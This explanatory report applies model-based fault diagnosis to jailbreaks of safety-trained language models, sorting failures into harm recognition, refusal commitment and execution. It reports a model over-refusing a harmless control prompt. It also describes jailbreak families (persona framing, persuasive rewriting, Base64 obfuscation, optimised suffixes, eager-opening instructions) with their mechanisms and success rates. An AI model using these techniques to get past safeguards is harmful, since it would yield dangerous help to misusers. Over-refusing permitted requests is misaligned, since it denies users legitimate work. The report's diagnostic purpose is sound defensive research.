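# How to tell whether a jailbreak works through a model's values, beliefs or planning

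## Jailbreaks and the three stages that can fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, for example, but users keep finding wordings that get the help anyway. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering when it should have refused, but the failure inside the model may differ. The model's processing may not have marked the request as harmful, it may have done so and the model complied anyway, or a refusal may have started to form but never reached the text.

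These cases can be diagnosed the way an engineer diagnoses a faulty machine. The engineer starts with a description of what each part does when it works, observes the machine misbehaving, and asks which parts could have failed. Model-based diagnosis, a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s, does this formally for circuits and other devices. No published work seems to have applied the full method to jailbreaks, so the three stages below and the names of the three faults were devised for this report. They are based on real experiments, most of which were designed to answer other questions.

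### Safety training and refusal

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts each next token well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including vile text. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it on examples of good replies, and then on people's preferences between replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the aims of this last step as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To be harmless, the model has to refuse some requests.

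*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, describes a common technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that rate well. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they devise attacks and train the model to refuse them. Neither technique removes what the model learned in pretraining, so the model can often still do what it refuses to do.

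In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined an attack precisely enough to test. The attacker starts with a prompt *P* that asks for something the developers trained the model to avoid, then submits a modified prompt *P′* in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to *P*. They sorted the outcomes by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, where the model had misunderstood *P′* or wandered off the subject. The unclear cases are easy to overlook, but they matter because a model that can't follow an attack hasn't resisted it. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive attacks in Indian languages, found that low attack success in some languages often reflected a weak grasp of the language rather than better safety.

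How easily attackers succeed now depends heavily on the model. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

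### The main families of attack

In persona framing, the attacker casts the model as a character or sets the request inside a story, so that a harmful answer counts as staying in role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 1,100 such prompts on three open models. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the prompts produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona.

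Persuasive rewriting leaves the request readable and surrounds it with reasons to comply, such as an expert's approval, an emergency or a chain of plausible arguments. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) suggest that it works because models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue in their training data. In *IndicSafeEval*, misrepresentation, logical argument and appeals to authority worked much better than appeals to confirmation bias.

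Obfuscation changes how a request is written, using a cipher, odd spelling or another language, but a capable model can still decode it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which compares seven models, includes obfuscation to test whether models detect harmful intent behind altered syntax.

Optimised suffixes, the least human of the four, are strings of tokens that a search program adds to the end of a request and keeps editing to make the model more likely to comply. They often read as gibberish. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best-known versions use the model's gradients to find the edits that would help most. This requires white-box access, meaning a view of the model's internals. But suffixes tuned on several open models at once have also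 worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to which the attackers had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read replies.

All four labels describe how someone makes the prompt, but they don't identify what fails in the model. The same persona prompt might keep one model from recognizing the harm, while another might still recognize it but be less likely to refuse.

### Tokens, layers and directions

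Nearly all current chat models are transformers. The model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, a special marker that closes the user's turn, and then the reply, which the model generates one token at a time. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which each layer of the network updates.

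A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the row. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

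where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) Since the parts only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. This running total is the residual stream.

A list of numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some properties correspond to directions in that space. A simple way to look for such a direction is to run many harmful and many harmless requests, average the vectors in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is $\phi$. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures how far a new vector $h$ lies along that direction. In two dimensions, with $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$, the vector $(3, 4)$ scores 5 and the vector $(4, -3)$ scores 0, though both have the same length. Researchers can also add a multiple of $\phi$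 to the residual stream during a run and see whether the behaviour changes, which tests whether the direction affects the behaviour or is only correlated with something that does.

Barez and colleagues call the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation with known exceptions. They add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only way the model represents refusal. So the model may still represent refusal even when the reading along the known direction is low.

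The vector's position also matters. The vector at the last token of the request carries information only from the text up to that point. The vector just before the reply begins is the last one the model computes before it produces the reply's first word. Researchers have found separate harmfulness and refusal directions at these two positions, which makes a stage-by-stage diagnosis conceivable.

### Language models as models of agents

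"Belief" and "value" are words for people, and their use for a next-token predictor needs some defence. The best-known one comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He starts from the belief-desire-intention model of human action, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs *B* about the state of the world and desires *D* that rank possible futures. From these it forms an intention *I*, and the intention leads to an action, which for a writer is an utterance *U*. Andreas pictures the text on the internet as the output of this process, repeated over a population of writers:

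$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

A language model trains only on what people write, but working out what sort of person is writing helps it predict how a document continues. Andreas therefore claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations cause what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind would.

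Andreas first demonstrates the idea with a toy example, an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets. He generated 10,000 short articles and trained a small network on them without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the propositions it generated were ones that type believes.

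The evidence from real text is narrower but similar. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive, and researchers controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote by fixing that unit at a high or low value. In another experiment, researchers edited a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. The evidence for desires is weaker. Prompts describing a careful, truthful professor raised the share of truthful answers on a set of trick questions from roughly 38% to 58%, but the researchers did not read or alter any internal state.

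Andreas adds the qualification that these beliefs belong to the agent the model is simulating at the moment, not to the model as a whole, which learned from writers who contradict one another. Lu and colleagues extend this picture to chat models, where post-training teaches the model to play one character, the Assistant, but ties the model to that role only loosely. A persona jailbreak may then work by replacing the character. If so, we can't clearly say whether "the model" still believed the request was harmful until we specify whose belief we mean. The definitions that follow therefore describe only what the model's processing does on a given prompt, whichever character it is playing.

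### Belief faults, value faults and planning faults

A model must complete three stages to reply safely to a harmful request, and each stage can fail. It must represent the request as harmful (harm recognition), commit to refusing it (refusal commitment), and produce reasoning and an answer that carry out the refusal (execution).

Suppose a customer hands a pharmacist a forged prescription and leaves with the pills. If the pharmacist thought the prescription was genuine, that is a belief fault. If she spotted the forgery but filled it anyway after hearing the customer's story, that is a value fault. If she decided not to fill it but then, out of habit, handed over the bag her assistant had already packed, that is a planning fault.

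In a belief fault, nothing in the model represents the request as harmful. For example, a user might send the request in a cipher that the model decodes well enough to answer, while the internal signal that normally accompanies harmful requests doesn't rise. In a value fault, the signal is present but the model doesn't commit to refusing, as could happen when a user backs a plainly worded request with the approval of a supposed expert. In a planning fault, the model commits to refusing, but the commitment doesn't carry through to the output. For example, a model might conclude in its written reasoning that it should decline, then give the instructions in its answer. These examples are only illustrations. Each fault is defined by the model's internal state, which the wording of an attack doesn't reveal, so whether a real cipher attack causes a belief fault has to be tested.

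Each kind of fault needs a different repair. After a belief fault, the developer needs to teach the model to recognise more harmful requests, for instance by training it on the disguises that got through. Training it to refuse more firmly would not help, because it does not see that the request is harmful. After a value fault, the model already recognises the harm, so the developer needs to train it to refuse under pressure. After a planning fault, the developer needs to train the model to stop partway through a bad answer, or add a separate check on the output.

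Knowing which stage failed also helps predict which other jailbreaks will work. If one cipher caused a belief fault, other ciphers that the model reads fluently should also cause trouble, while flattery in plain English should have little effect. If an appeal to authority caused a value fault, equally forceful appeals of other kinds should succeed too, across many different harmful requests. If the fault was in planning, almost anything that gets the model to start answering should work, whatever the argument. These predictions follow from the definitions and could be wrong for a particular model.

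There is some evidence that fixing one weakness does not fix others. Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, a 2023 model that Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Every role-play attack failed, but for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test set, at least one other attack succeeded.

Lu and colleagues tested a defense against jailbreaks that pull a model out of its default character. They measured how far the model's activations lie along an "Assistant Axis", the direction that separates this character from the others it can play, and raised that value whenever it fell below a minimum. On persona jailbreaks, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four capability tests. The method makes sense if an attack works by changing the model's character, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help against a cipher. The remaining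 harmful responses mean either that the minimum was too low or that a change of character doesn't fully explain even persona attacks.

### Two difficulties with the definitions

Calling a request harmful combines a prediction that answering it will probably lead to certain events with a judgement that those events are bad enough to matter. Two people can agree about who will read a guide to picking locks and still disagree about whether publishing it is harmful. So harm recognition, which was classified above as a belief, is also partly a value judgement.

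In Andreas's rough test, a belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. A model's internal harm signal looks like a belief in that it rises and falls with the request, but it looks more like a desire in that developers' choices in training set the line between harmful and harmless.

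Persuasion jailbreaks are hard to classify because "belief fault" covers both the model's estimate of misuse and its standard for what counts as harm. If a user falsely claims to be a toxicologist and the harm signal drops, the model may have lowered its estimate or loosened its standard. If it lowered its estimate by a reasonable amount given the claim, it isn't obvious that any stage failed. The workable approach is to use "belief fault" to mean a failure to represent harm by the standard the developers trained in, and to test the estimate and the standard separately where possible. It may be impossible to distinguish beliefs from values by behaviour alone.

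The term "value fault" is also too strong, because a tendency to refuse is not a value, and either can occur without the other. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused harmful requests inside role-play prompts, but it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same prompts. The look of the prompt, not concern about harm, triggered those refusals. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant character, harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell sharply, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly the models still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. For example, a model asked about sabotaging a business responded with boycotts and complaints to regulators.

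A value fault means only that the model did not commit to refusing after it recognized the harm. This could happen in a model with a deep aversion to causing harm or in one with a shallow reflex. The boycott answers pose a different problem, because a scheme that treats refusal as the only safe outcome would count them as failures.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Later work on jailbreaks most often starts from an explanation that predates these internal measurements. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails for two reasons. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt that sets safety against the other two. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so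 a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse.

They tested the idea by using it to build attacks. For competing objectives, they told the model to open its reply with an eager phrase. GPT-4 then complied with 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting. It complied with 25% when the prompt included rules against the usual language of refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed. For mismatched generalisation, they wrote the requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, and GPT-4 complied with 34%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Combining attacks worked best, with GPT-4 complying with up to 94% of requests. These models were replaced long ago, but the comparisons between each attack and its control are still useful.

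Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not fix either problem, and that greater capability could create new vulnerabilities, as it did with Base64. Later evidence is consistent with this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks hardly predict resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Every system in that comparison was eventually jailbroken, though for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering investment.

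In textbook cases, competing objectives roughly correspond to value faults, and mismatched generalisation to belief faults. But both causes arise in training, whereas the stages describe what happens on a single prompt, and one cause can produce failures at several stages.

| Stage | Through competing objectives | Through mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | No clear route | Safety training never covered this form of request, and nothing marks it as harmful |
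| Refusal commitment | Following instructions outweighs refusing | The harm registers, but training tied refusal only to familiar forms |
| Execution | Once an answer has begun, continuing outweighs turning back | Training included few replies that start to comply and then stop |

The entries are inferences from the 2023 account, not results it reports, but its figures show why the simple equation fails. GPT-4 complied with 9% of the test set when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. If the attack worked just by hiding the harm in the request, encoding the reply should have added little. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written helps determine whether the model refuses, and that encoding weakens this effect. That is a failure in execution, even though the attack is commonly cited as an example of mismatched generalisation.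 With 32 requests in the set, the gap between 9% and 34% is about eight requests, so the evidence is only suggestive.

It is just as hard to tell which stage fails when a jailbreak asks the model to begin its reply eagerly. Wei and colleagues think the model follows this harmless-looking instruction, then continues because switching to a refusal would be improbable text. This is a planning fault only if the model had already committed to refusing. If the instruction kept that commitment from forming, it is a value fault, and the output would be the same in both cases.

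In one of their side experiments, they asked GPT-4, acting as an assistant building a content filter, to pick out the suspicious words in a harmful request, and it picked the right ones. But their prompt had already described the request as undesirable, so the result shows only that the model could locate the harm once told it was there. It isn't direct evidence of recognition without refusal, which would require the model to register the harm unprompted while answering a jailbreak.

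*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, because attacks that the model could withstand one at a time succeeded when combined. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, in which training included too few examples of some kinds of harmful request, so small changes to the prompt can get the model to answer. Optimised suffixes seem to fit this cause best, but knowing the cause doesn't show which stage they made fail. A program that searches only for compliance will accept any string that works, whether it masks the harm, blocks the commitment or forces an agreeable first word.

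## Writing the stage model and computing minimal diagnoses

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) distinguishes two ways to diagnose a faulty device. An engineer can use rules learned from experience about which part usually causes which symptom, or work from first principles, using only a description of how the device should behave and a record of what it did.

Rules of thumb are of little use for jailbreaks, because no one has a large collection of attacks whose failed stage is known. They also transfer poorly between systems. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) gives the example of a mechanic's rule that a car with working lights doesn't have a flat battery. The rule fails for a car with two batteries. Likewise, a rule that ciphers hide the harm in a request might hold for one language model and fail for another.

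### Diagnosis as restoring consistency

In Reiter's theory, a system consists of components and a system description, a set of logical statements about how the components behave. The description uses the predicate *AB*, short for "abnormal", where $AB(c)$ means that component $c$ is faulty and $\neg AB(c)$ means that it works. Observations are also logical statements, for example about the values of a circuit's inputs and outputs.

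Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a circuit with two gates as an example. The And gate, *A*, turns its output *x* on only if inputs *a* and *b* are both on. The Or gate, *O*, turns the final output *d* on if either *x* or a third input, *c*, is on. In symbols,

$$\neg AB(A) \rightarrow (x \leftrightarrow (a \land b)), \qquad \neg AB(O) \rightarrow (d \leftrightarrow (x \lor c)),$$

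where $\rightarrow$ means "if … then" and $\leftrightarrow$ means "exactly when".

Suppose *a* and *c* are on, but *b* and *d* are off. The two gates can't both be working, because a working Or gate would turn *d* on whenever *c* is on. To find the fault, we withdraw assumptions until the contradiction disappears. If we stop assuming only that *A* works, the contradiction remains, because *O* should still have turned *d* on. It disappears when we stop assuming that *O* works, so {*O*} is a diagnosis. {*A*, *O*} is also a diagnosis, since both gates could be broken, but we don't need a fault in *A* to explain why *d* is off.

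More generally, a set of components $\Delta$ is a diagnosis if the statements in

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \notin \Delta\}$$

can all be true together, where *SD* is the system description and *OBS* the observations. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a diagnosis. Reiter kept only the minimal ones, on the principle that we shouldn't assume more faults than we need.

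This test is weak because a diagnosis only has to be compatible with the observations, not predict them. For example, the description allows a broken Or gate to turn *d* off or leave it on. Struss contrasts this with abductive diagnosis, in which the assumed fault must logically imply the observations. The weaker test is more realistic for jailbreaks, because we can know that a model failed to commit to refusing without knowing what it will write instead.

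### Conflicts and hitting sets

A system with *n* components has $2^n$ possible sets of faulty components, too many to check one by one in a large circuit. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) and, independently, Reiter narrowed the search by using conflicts. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations.

*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) shows how this works with an alarm system for a medicine cooling room. Component *D* computes the difference between two temperature readings, and *T* computes their average. Alarm *A₁* should sound if the difference is at least 1, and alarm *A₂* if the average minus the difference is at least 5. The sensors read 5 and 7, but *A₁* stays silent and *A₂* sounds.

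Both alarms are wrong. The difference is 2 and *A₁* should have sounded, so *D* and *A₁* can't both be working. The average is 6, and 6 − 2 = 4 is below 5. *A₂* should have stayed silent, so *D*, *T* and *A₂* can't all be working. The minimal conflicts are {*D*, *A₁*} and {*D*, *T*, *A₂*}.

Any diagnosis must include at least one member of each conflict. A set that does so is called a hitting set, and the minimal ones here are {*D*}, {*A₁*, *T*} and {*A₁*, *A₂*}. A minimal diagnosis can have more faults than another diagnosis. For example, {*A₁*, *T*} has more faults than {*D*}, but it is minimal because neither of its faults is enough without the other.

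Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. Suppose the components in $\Delta$ are faulty and the rest work. This is possible only if the rest don't contain a whole conflict, that is, only if $\Delta$ includes at least one member of every conflict. A single faulty component can therefore explain all the observations only if it belongs to every conflict.

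Reiter's algorithm finds the hitting sets by growing a tree. It starts with one conflict and makes a branch for each member. On each branch, it looks for a conflict that the components chosen so far don't hit and makes a new branch for each member of that conflict. It repeats this until every conflict is hit. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that the original version could miss diagnoses and published a corrected one in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. Our model has only three stages, so we can find the hitting sets by hand.

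### A stage model for refusal

To apply this method to jailbreaks, we need rules for the three stages. The ones below come from no published source. They simply put the stages into Reiter's form. Let *B* stand for harm recognition, *V* for refusal commitment and *P* for execution, after beliefs, values and planning. Let *q* mean that the request is harmful, *h* that the model represents it as harmful, *r* that the model commits to refusing, and *o* that the output refuses. Then

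$$\neg AB(B) \rightarrow (q \rightarrow h), \qquad \neg AB(V) \rightarrow (h \rightarrow r), \qquad \neg AB(P) \rightarrow (r \rightarrow o).$$

If *B* works, a harmful request produces recognition. If *V* works, recognition produces commitment, and if *P* works, commitment produces a refusal.

Suppose the model complies with a harmful request, so *q* is true and *o* is false. If all three stages had worked, the request would have led to recognition, then commitment, then a refusal. So {*B*, *V*, *P*} is a conflict. No smaller set is a conflict, because a fault in any one stage is enough to prevent the refusal. That gives three minimal diagnoses, {*B*}, {*V*} and {*P*}, and we can't determine which is right from compliance alone.

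If researchers can also read *h* from the model's activations, they can narrow this down. When *h* is present, *V* and *P* can't both be working, so the minimal conflict shrinks to {*V*, *P*} and the minimal diagnoses are {*V*} and {*P*}. When *h* is absent, *B* has failed, which is enough to explain the compliance. Reading *r* as well lets researchers distinguish a fault in *V* from a fault in *P*.

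| What researchers observe on a harmful request | Minimal conflicts | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies | {*B*, *V*, *P*} | {*B*}, {*V*}, {*P*} |
| It complies, and *h* is present | {*V*, *P*} | {*V*}, {*P*} |
| It complies, and *h* is absent | {*B*} | {*B*} |
| It complies, *h* is present and *r* is absent | {*V*} | {*V*} |
| It complies, and *h* and *r* are both present | {*P*} | {*P*} |
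| It complies with *h* absent, and still complies when researchers force *h* on | {*B*}, {*V*, *P*} | {*B*, *V*}, {*B*, *P*} |

The last row needs two runs. In the first, *h* is absent, so the minimal diagnosis is {*B*}. The researchers then run the same prompt with *h* forced on, for instance by adding the harmfulness direction to the residual stream. If only *B* were faulty, the model should now refuse. If it still complies, *V* and *P* can't both be working, which adds the conflict {*V*, *P*}.

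De Kleer and Williams update the list by keeping every diagnosis that already hits the new conflict, extending each of the others by one member of that conflict, and dropping any that are no longer minimal. Here {*B*} doesn't hit {*V*, *P*}, so {*B*, *V*} and {*B*, *P*} replace it.

Reiter showed that, in general, more evidence can lead to more candidates, each with more faults. If every current diagnosis predicts the result of a measurement, then any new diagnosis after the measurement consists of an old one that predicted wrongly, plus at least one more fault. In one of his examples, a circuit of three multipliers and two adders has four minimal diagnoses with one or two faults each. Each predicts that the middle multiplier's output will be either 4 or 6. When the measured output is 5, all four fail, and four diagnoses with three faults each replace them.

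A developer who stops after finding *h* absent might train the model to recognise the disguised request and then find that the jailbreak still works. In the first run, the only fault was in belief, since the model never represented the harm and so had nothing to act on. $AB(V)$ means that *V* would fail on this prompt if a harm signal reached it, so the fault can stay hidden until someone supplies that signal.

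### Faults that persist across runs

Combining the two runs in this way assumes that a stage that is faulty in one run is also faulty in the other. The values of *h*, *r* and *o* can differ between runs, but $AB(V)$ has the same value in both. De Kleer and Williams made the same assumption for circuits, which ruled out parts that fail only intermittently.

They also assumed that taking a measurement doesn't affect the device. Reading a model's activations meets this condition because it only copies numbers out of the run, but forcing *h* on changes the run. If the researchers push the activations far outside their usual range, they might break *V* themselves, and then they could learn nothing about the original jailbreak from the conflict {*V*, *P*}.

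A fault in *V* has to mean that *V* fails on a particular prompt, because a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, and a stage that fails on the jailbreak may have worked on the plain request. We can therefore assume persistence only across runs of the same prompt, whereas in a circuit it is natural to assume that a fault persists across inputs, since a burnt-out gate stays burnt out.

Even then, chance can affect the outcome, because models usually choose each token partly at random. The same prompt may get a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. The activations at the prompt's tokens are normally the same in both runs, so the difference must arise after the reply begins. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the result may not represent what users see.

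### What several observations add

When faults persist across runs, a diagnosis has to fit every run. Suppose researchers see only that the model complied in one run, but also find *h* present in another run of the same prompt. The first run leaves {*B*}, {*V*} and {*P*} as possible diagnoses, while the second leaves only {*V*} and {*P*}, which explain both runs. If faults could come and go, we could infer nothing about the first run from the second.

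Hipler and colleagues treat multi-observation diagnosis and temporal diagnosis as different problems. In multi-observation diagnosis, each component is either faulty or working throughout. We find the minimal diagnoses by combining one minimal diagnosis from each observation and discarding any combination that contains a smaller one. In temporal diagnosis, a component can be faulty at some times and not at others, so a diagnosis lists which components failed and when.

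The choice matters when researchers try one attack on several requests. Suppose they put the same persona around a question about fraud and a question about weapons, and the model answers both. On the fraud question *h* is present, so *V* or *P* failed. On the weapons question *h* is absent, so *B* failed. If we treat the faults as persistent, we get {*B*, *V*} and {*B*, *P*}, which implies, without evidence, that *V* or *P* would also have failed on the weapons question. It is safer to record a separate diagnosis for each prompt and to claim a shared fault only if the same stage keeps failing.

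If the failures do share a cause, diagnosing them together is better than counting how often each explanation comes up. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short C program that should print the largest of three numbers. Its conditions on lines 5, 8 and 11 are all wrong, and it fails three tests. BugAssist, an older tool, diagnoses each test separately and ranks the explanations by how often they appear. It identifies lines 4 and 13 as faulty, but these only read the input and print the third number. Another tool, SNIPER, combines the diagnoses from the separate tests. It returns the correct set of three lines along with 1,296 other sets.

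Orvalho and colleagues' tool, CFaults, combines all the failing tests into one optimisation problem and returns only minimal diagnoses. On two collections of C programs, it located faults in 31% more programs than BugAssist and 36% more than SNIPER. A researcher who diagnosed 40 jailbreak runs separately and reported the most common stage could repeat BugAssist's error, because the most common diagnosis may not explain all the failures.

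### One-way rules, two-way rules and fault models

The stage rules cover only what should happen when a request is harmful, so a model that refused every request would satisfy all of them. We could make them stricter by replacing $h \rightarrow r$ with $h \leftrightarrow r$ and changing the other two rules in the same way. Refusing a harmless request would then also be a conflict. This would catch cases like Claude v1.3, which refused a harmless control request inside a role-play prompt. The results in the table would stay the same.

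A different change is to replace the rule $\neg AB(V) \rightarrow (h \rightarrow r)$ with $\neg AB(V) \leftrightarrow (h \rightarrow r)$. A faulty stage may still happen to behave correctly under the first rule, but under the second a stage is faulty only if it misbehaves, so correct behaviour proves that it works. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, show the effect with two inverters in a row, each of which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If 0 goes in and 0 comes out, either both inverters work or both are faulty, because a single fault would have produced a 1.

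This stricter rule describes a single jailbreak run well but causes errors when we combine runs. Suppose *h* is absent in the first run. *V* has received no harm signal, so the rule $h \rightarrow r$ is trivially true and the two-way version counts *V* as working. If we carry that verdict over to a second run, where the researchers force *h* on and the model still complies, we have to blame *P*. We would have judged *V* to be working from a run that never tested it. The stage model uses one-way rules to avoid this mistake.

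The usual stage rules also describe only normal behaviour, which Hipler and colleagues call a weak fault model. An explicit fault model adds rules for what a component does when it fails. De Kleer and colleagues return to the two inverters, this time with 0 going in and 1 coming out, so at least one inverter must be faulty. If we know nothing about how inverters fail, it could be the first, the second or both.

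Now suppose a faulty inverter always either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged. If both inverters were faulty, the second couldn't be stuck at 0, because it is outputting 1, so it would have to be passing through a 1 from the first. But then the first would be turning 0 into 1, as a working inverter does, so the two can't both be faulty.

Struss and Dressler (1989) added this kind of knowledge to de Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine, in *Physical Negation*. Their version could check whether a suspected fault would explain the observations, and it could sometimes prove that a component was working. In the stage model, we might add the rule that a faulty *B* always leaves *h* absent on the prompt in question. Finding *h* present would then show that *B* is not faulty. Without that rule, {*B*, *V*} is still a possible diagnosis, though not a minimal one.

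However, a fault model can lead us to rule out a faulty component if its list of possible failures is incomplete. Engineers may know the common ways an inverter fails, but nobody has a complete list of the ways refusal commitment can fail in a language model. De Kleer and colleagues point out that if we don't know all the ways a component can fail, we can't infer much from knowing that it is faulty unless we use probabilities.

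Fault models also make the results harder to summarise. With rules for normal behaviour only, adding faults to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, so the minimal diagnoses represent all the others. De Kleer and colleagues proved that they do so only when every minimal conflict means that at least one component in some set is faulty. With fault models, we can also learn that at least one component in a set is working, as with the inverters. The minimal diagnoses then no longer show which larger combinations of faults are possible.

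### When a faulty stage counts as a cause

Calling a stage faulty suggests that it caused the harmful answer. Bertossi makes this connection precise using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, whose basic idea is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. In a diagnosis, the change is to switch a component from assumed working to assumed faulty, and the outcome is whether the description and the observations are consistent.

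A component is a counterfactual cause if switching it alone restores consistency. Bertossi shows that this happens exactly when that component alone is a diagnosis. So when we know only that the model complied, *B*, *V* and *P* are all counterfactual causes. A fault in any one of them would be enough to explain the answer, but that doesn't mean all three caused it.

A component can also be an actual cause if switching it restores consistency only after we have switched some others, and switching those others isn't enough without it. The others form its contingency set, $\Gamma$. Bertossi shows that a component is an actual cause, with a minimal contingency set, exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The rest of that diagnosis is the contingency set. Its responsibility is

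$$\mathrm{Resp}(c) = \frac{1}{1 + |\Gamma|},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the smallest contingency set for $c$. A component that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0. In the two-gate circuit, *O* has responsibility 1 and *A* has 0.

In the experiment that forces *h* on, the minimal diagnoses are {*B*, *V*} and {*B*, *P*}. Each of the three stages needs one other to form a diagnosis, so each has responsibility 1/2. But *B* appears in both diagnoses, so it must be faulty, while *V* and *P* are alternatives. Responsibility scores don't show this difference, so researchers should report the list of diagnoses alongside them.

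Bertossi notes that the definition works even when we know only a system's normal inputs and outputs. It can therefore apply to a model that researchers can only query, although the stages will all score 1 if compliance is the only evidence. He also points out that purely logical rules don't distinguish causes from effects. A structural causal model does, because it computes each variable from the ones before it. In the stage model, forcing *h* on can therefore change *r* and *o* but can't make the request itself harmful.

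Still, switching an assumption in the stage model doesn't repair a stage in the network. If {*V*} is a diagnosis, the stage model implies that a working *V* would have led to a refusal. Whether that is true of the network depends on whether the stage model is right.

### A trained network has no blueprint

The main objection to this method is that nobody designed a language model to recognise harm, then commit to refusing, then carry out the refusal. In the usual engineering situation, as Struss describes it, a well-designed system worked before and one or two of its parts have now failed. A jailbroken model may never have handled the prompt in question correctly, and researchers chose the stages to describe the model.

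De Kleer and Williams distinguish two tasks that begin with a mismatch between a thing and its description. In troubleshooting, we assume that the description is right and conclude that a part is broken. In forming a scientific theory, we assume that the thing is right and change the description. With jailbreaks we can't safely assume either, so the conflict {*V*, *P*} could mean that one of those stages failed or that the model isn't organized into those stages.

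Suppose a model usually refuses because certain words in a request directly trigger a refusal. It also represents harm, but that representation doesn't affect whether it refuses. When an attacker rewords the request to avoid the trigger words, the model complies, and researchers find *h* present and *r* absent. The stage model gives the diagnosis {*V*}, a failure to act on recognised harm. But the rewording didn't break the link from *h* to *r*, because the model had no such link even on plain requests.

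Reiter's theory has a related limit. It requires a fixed list of components that might fail, and he acknowledged that it couldn't handle bridge faults, in which an unintended connection forms between parts of a circuit. The word trigger is a connection that the stage model leaves out, so a diagnosis has to attribute its effects to one of the three stages.

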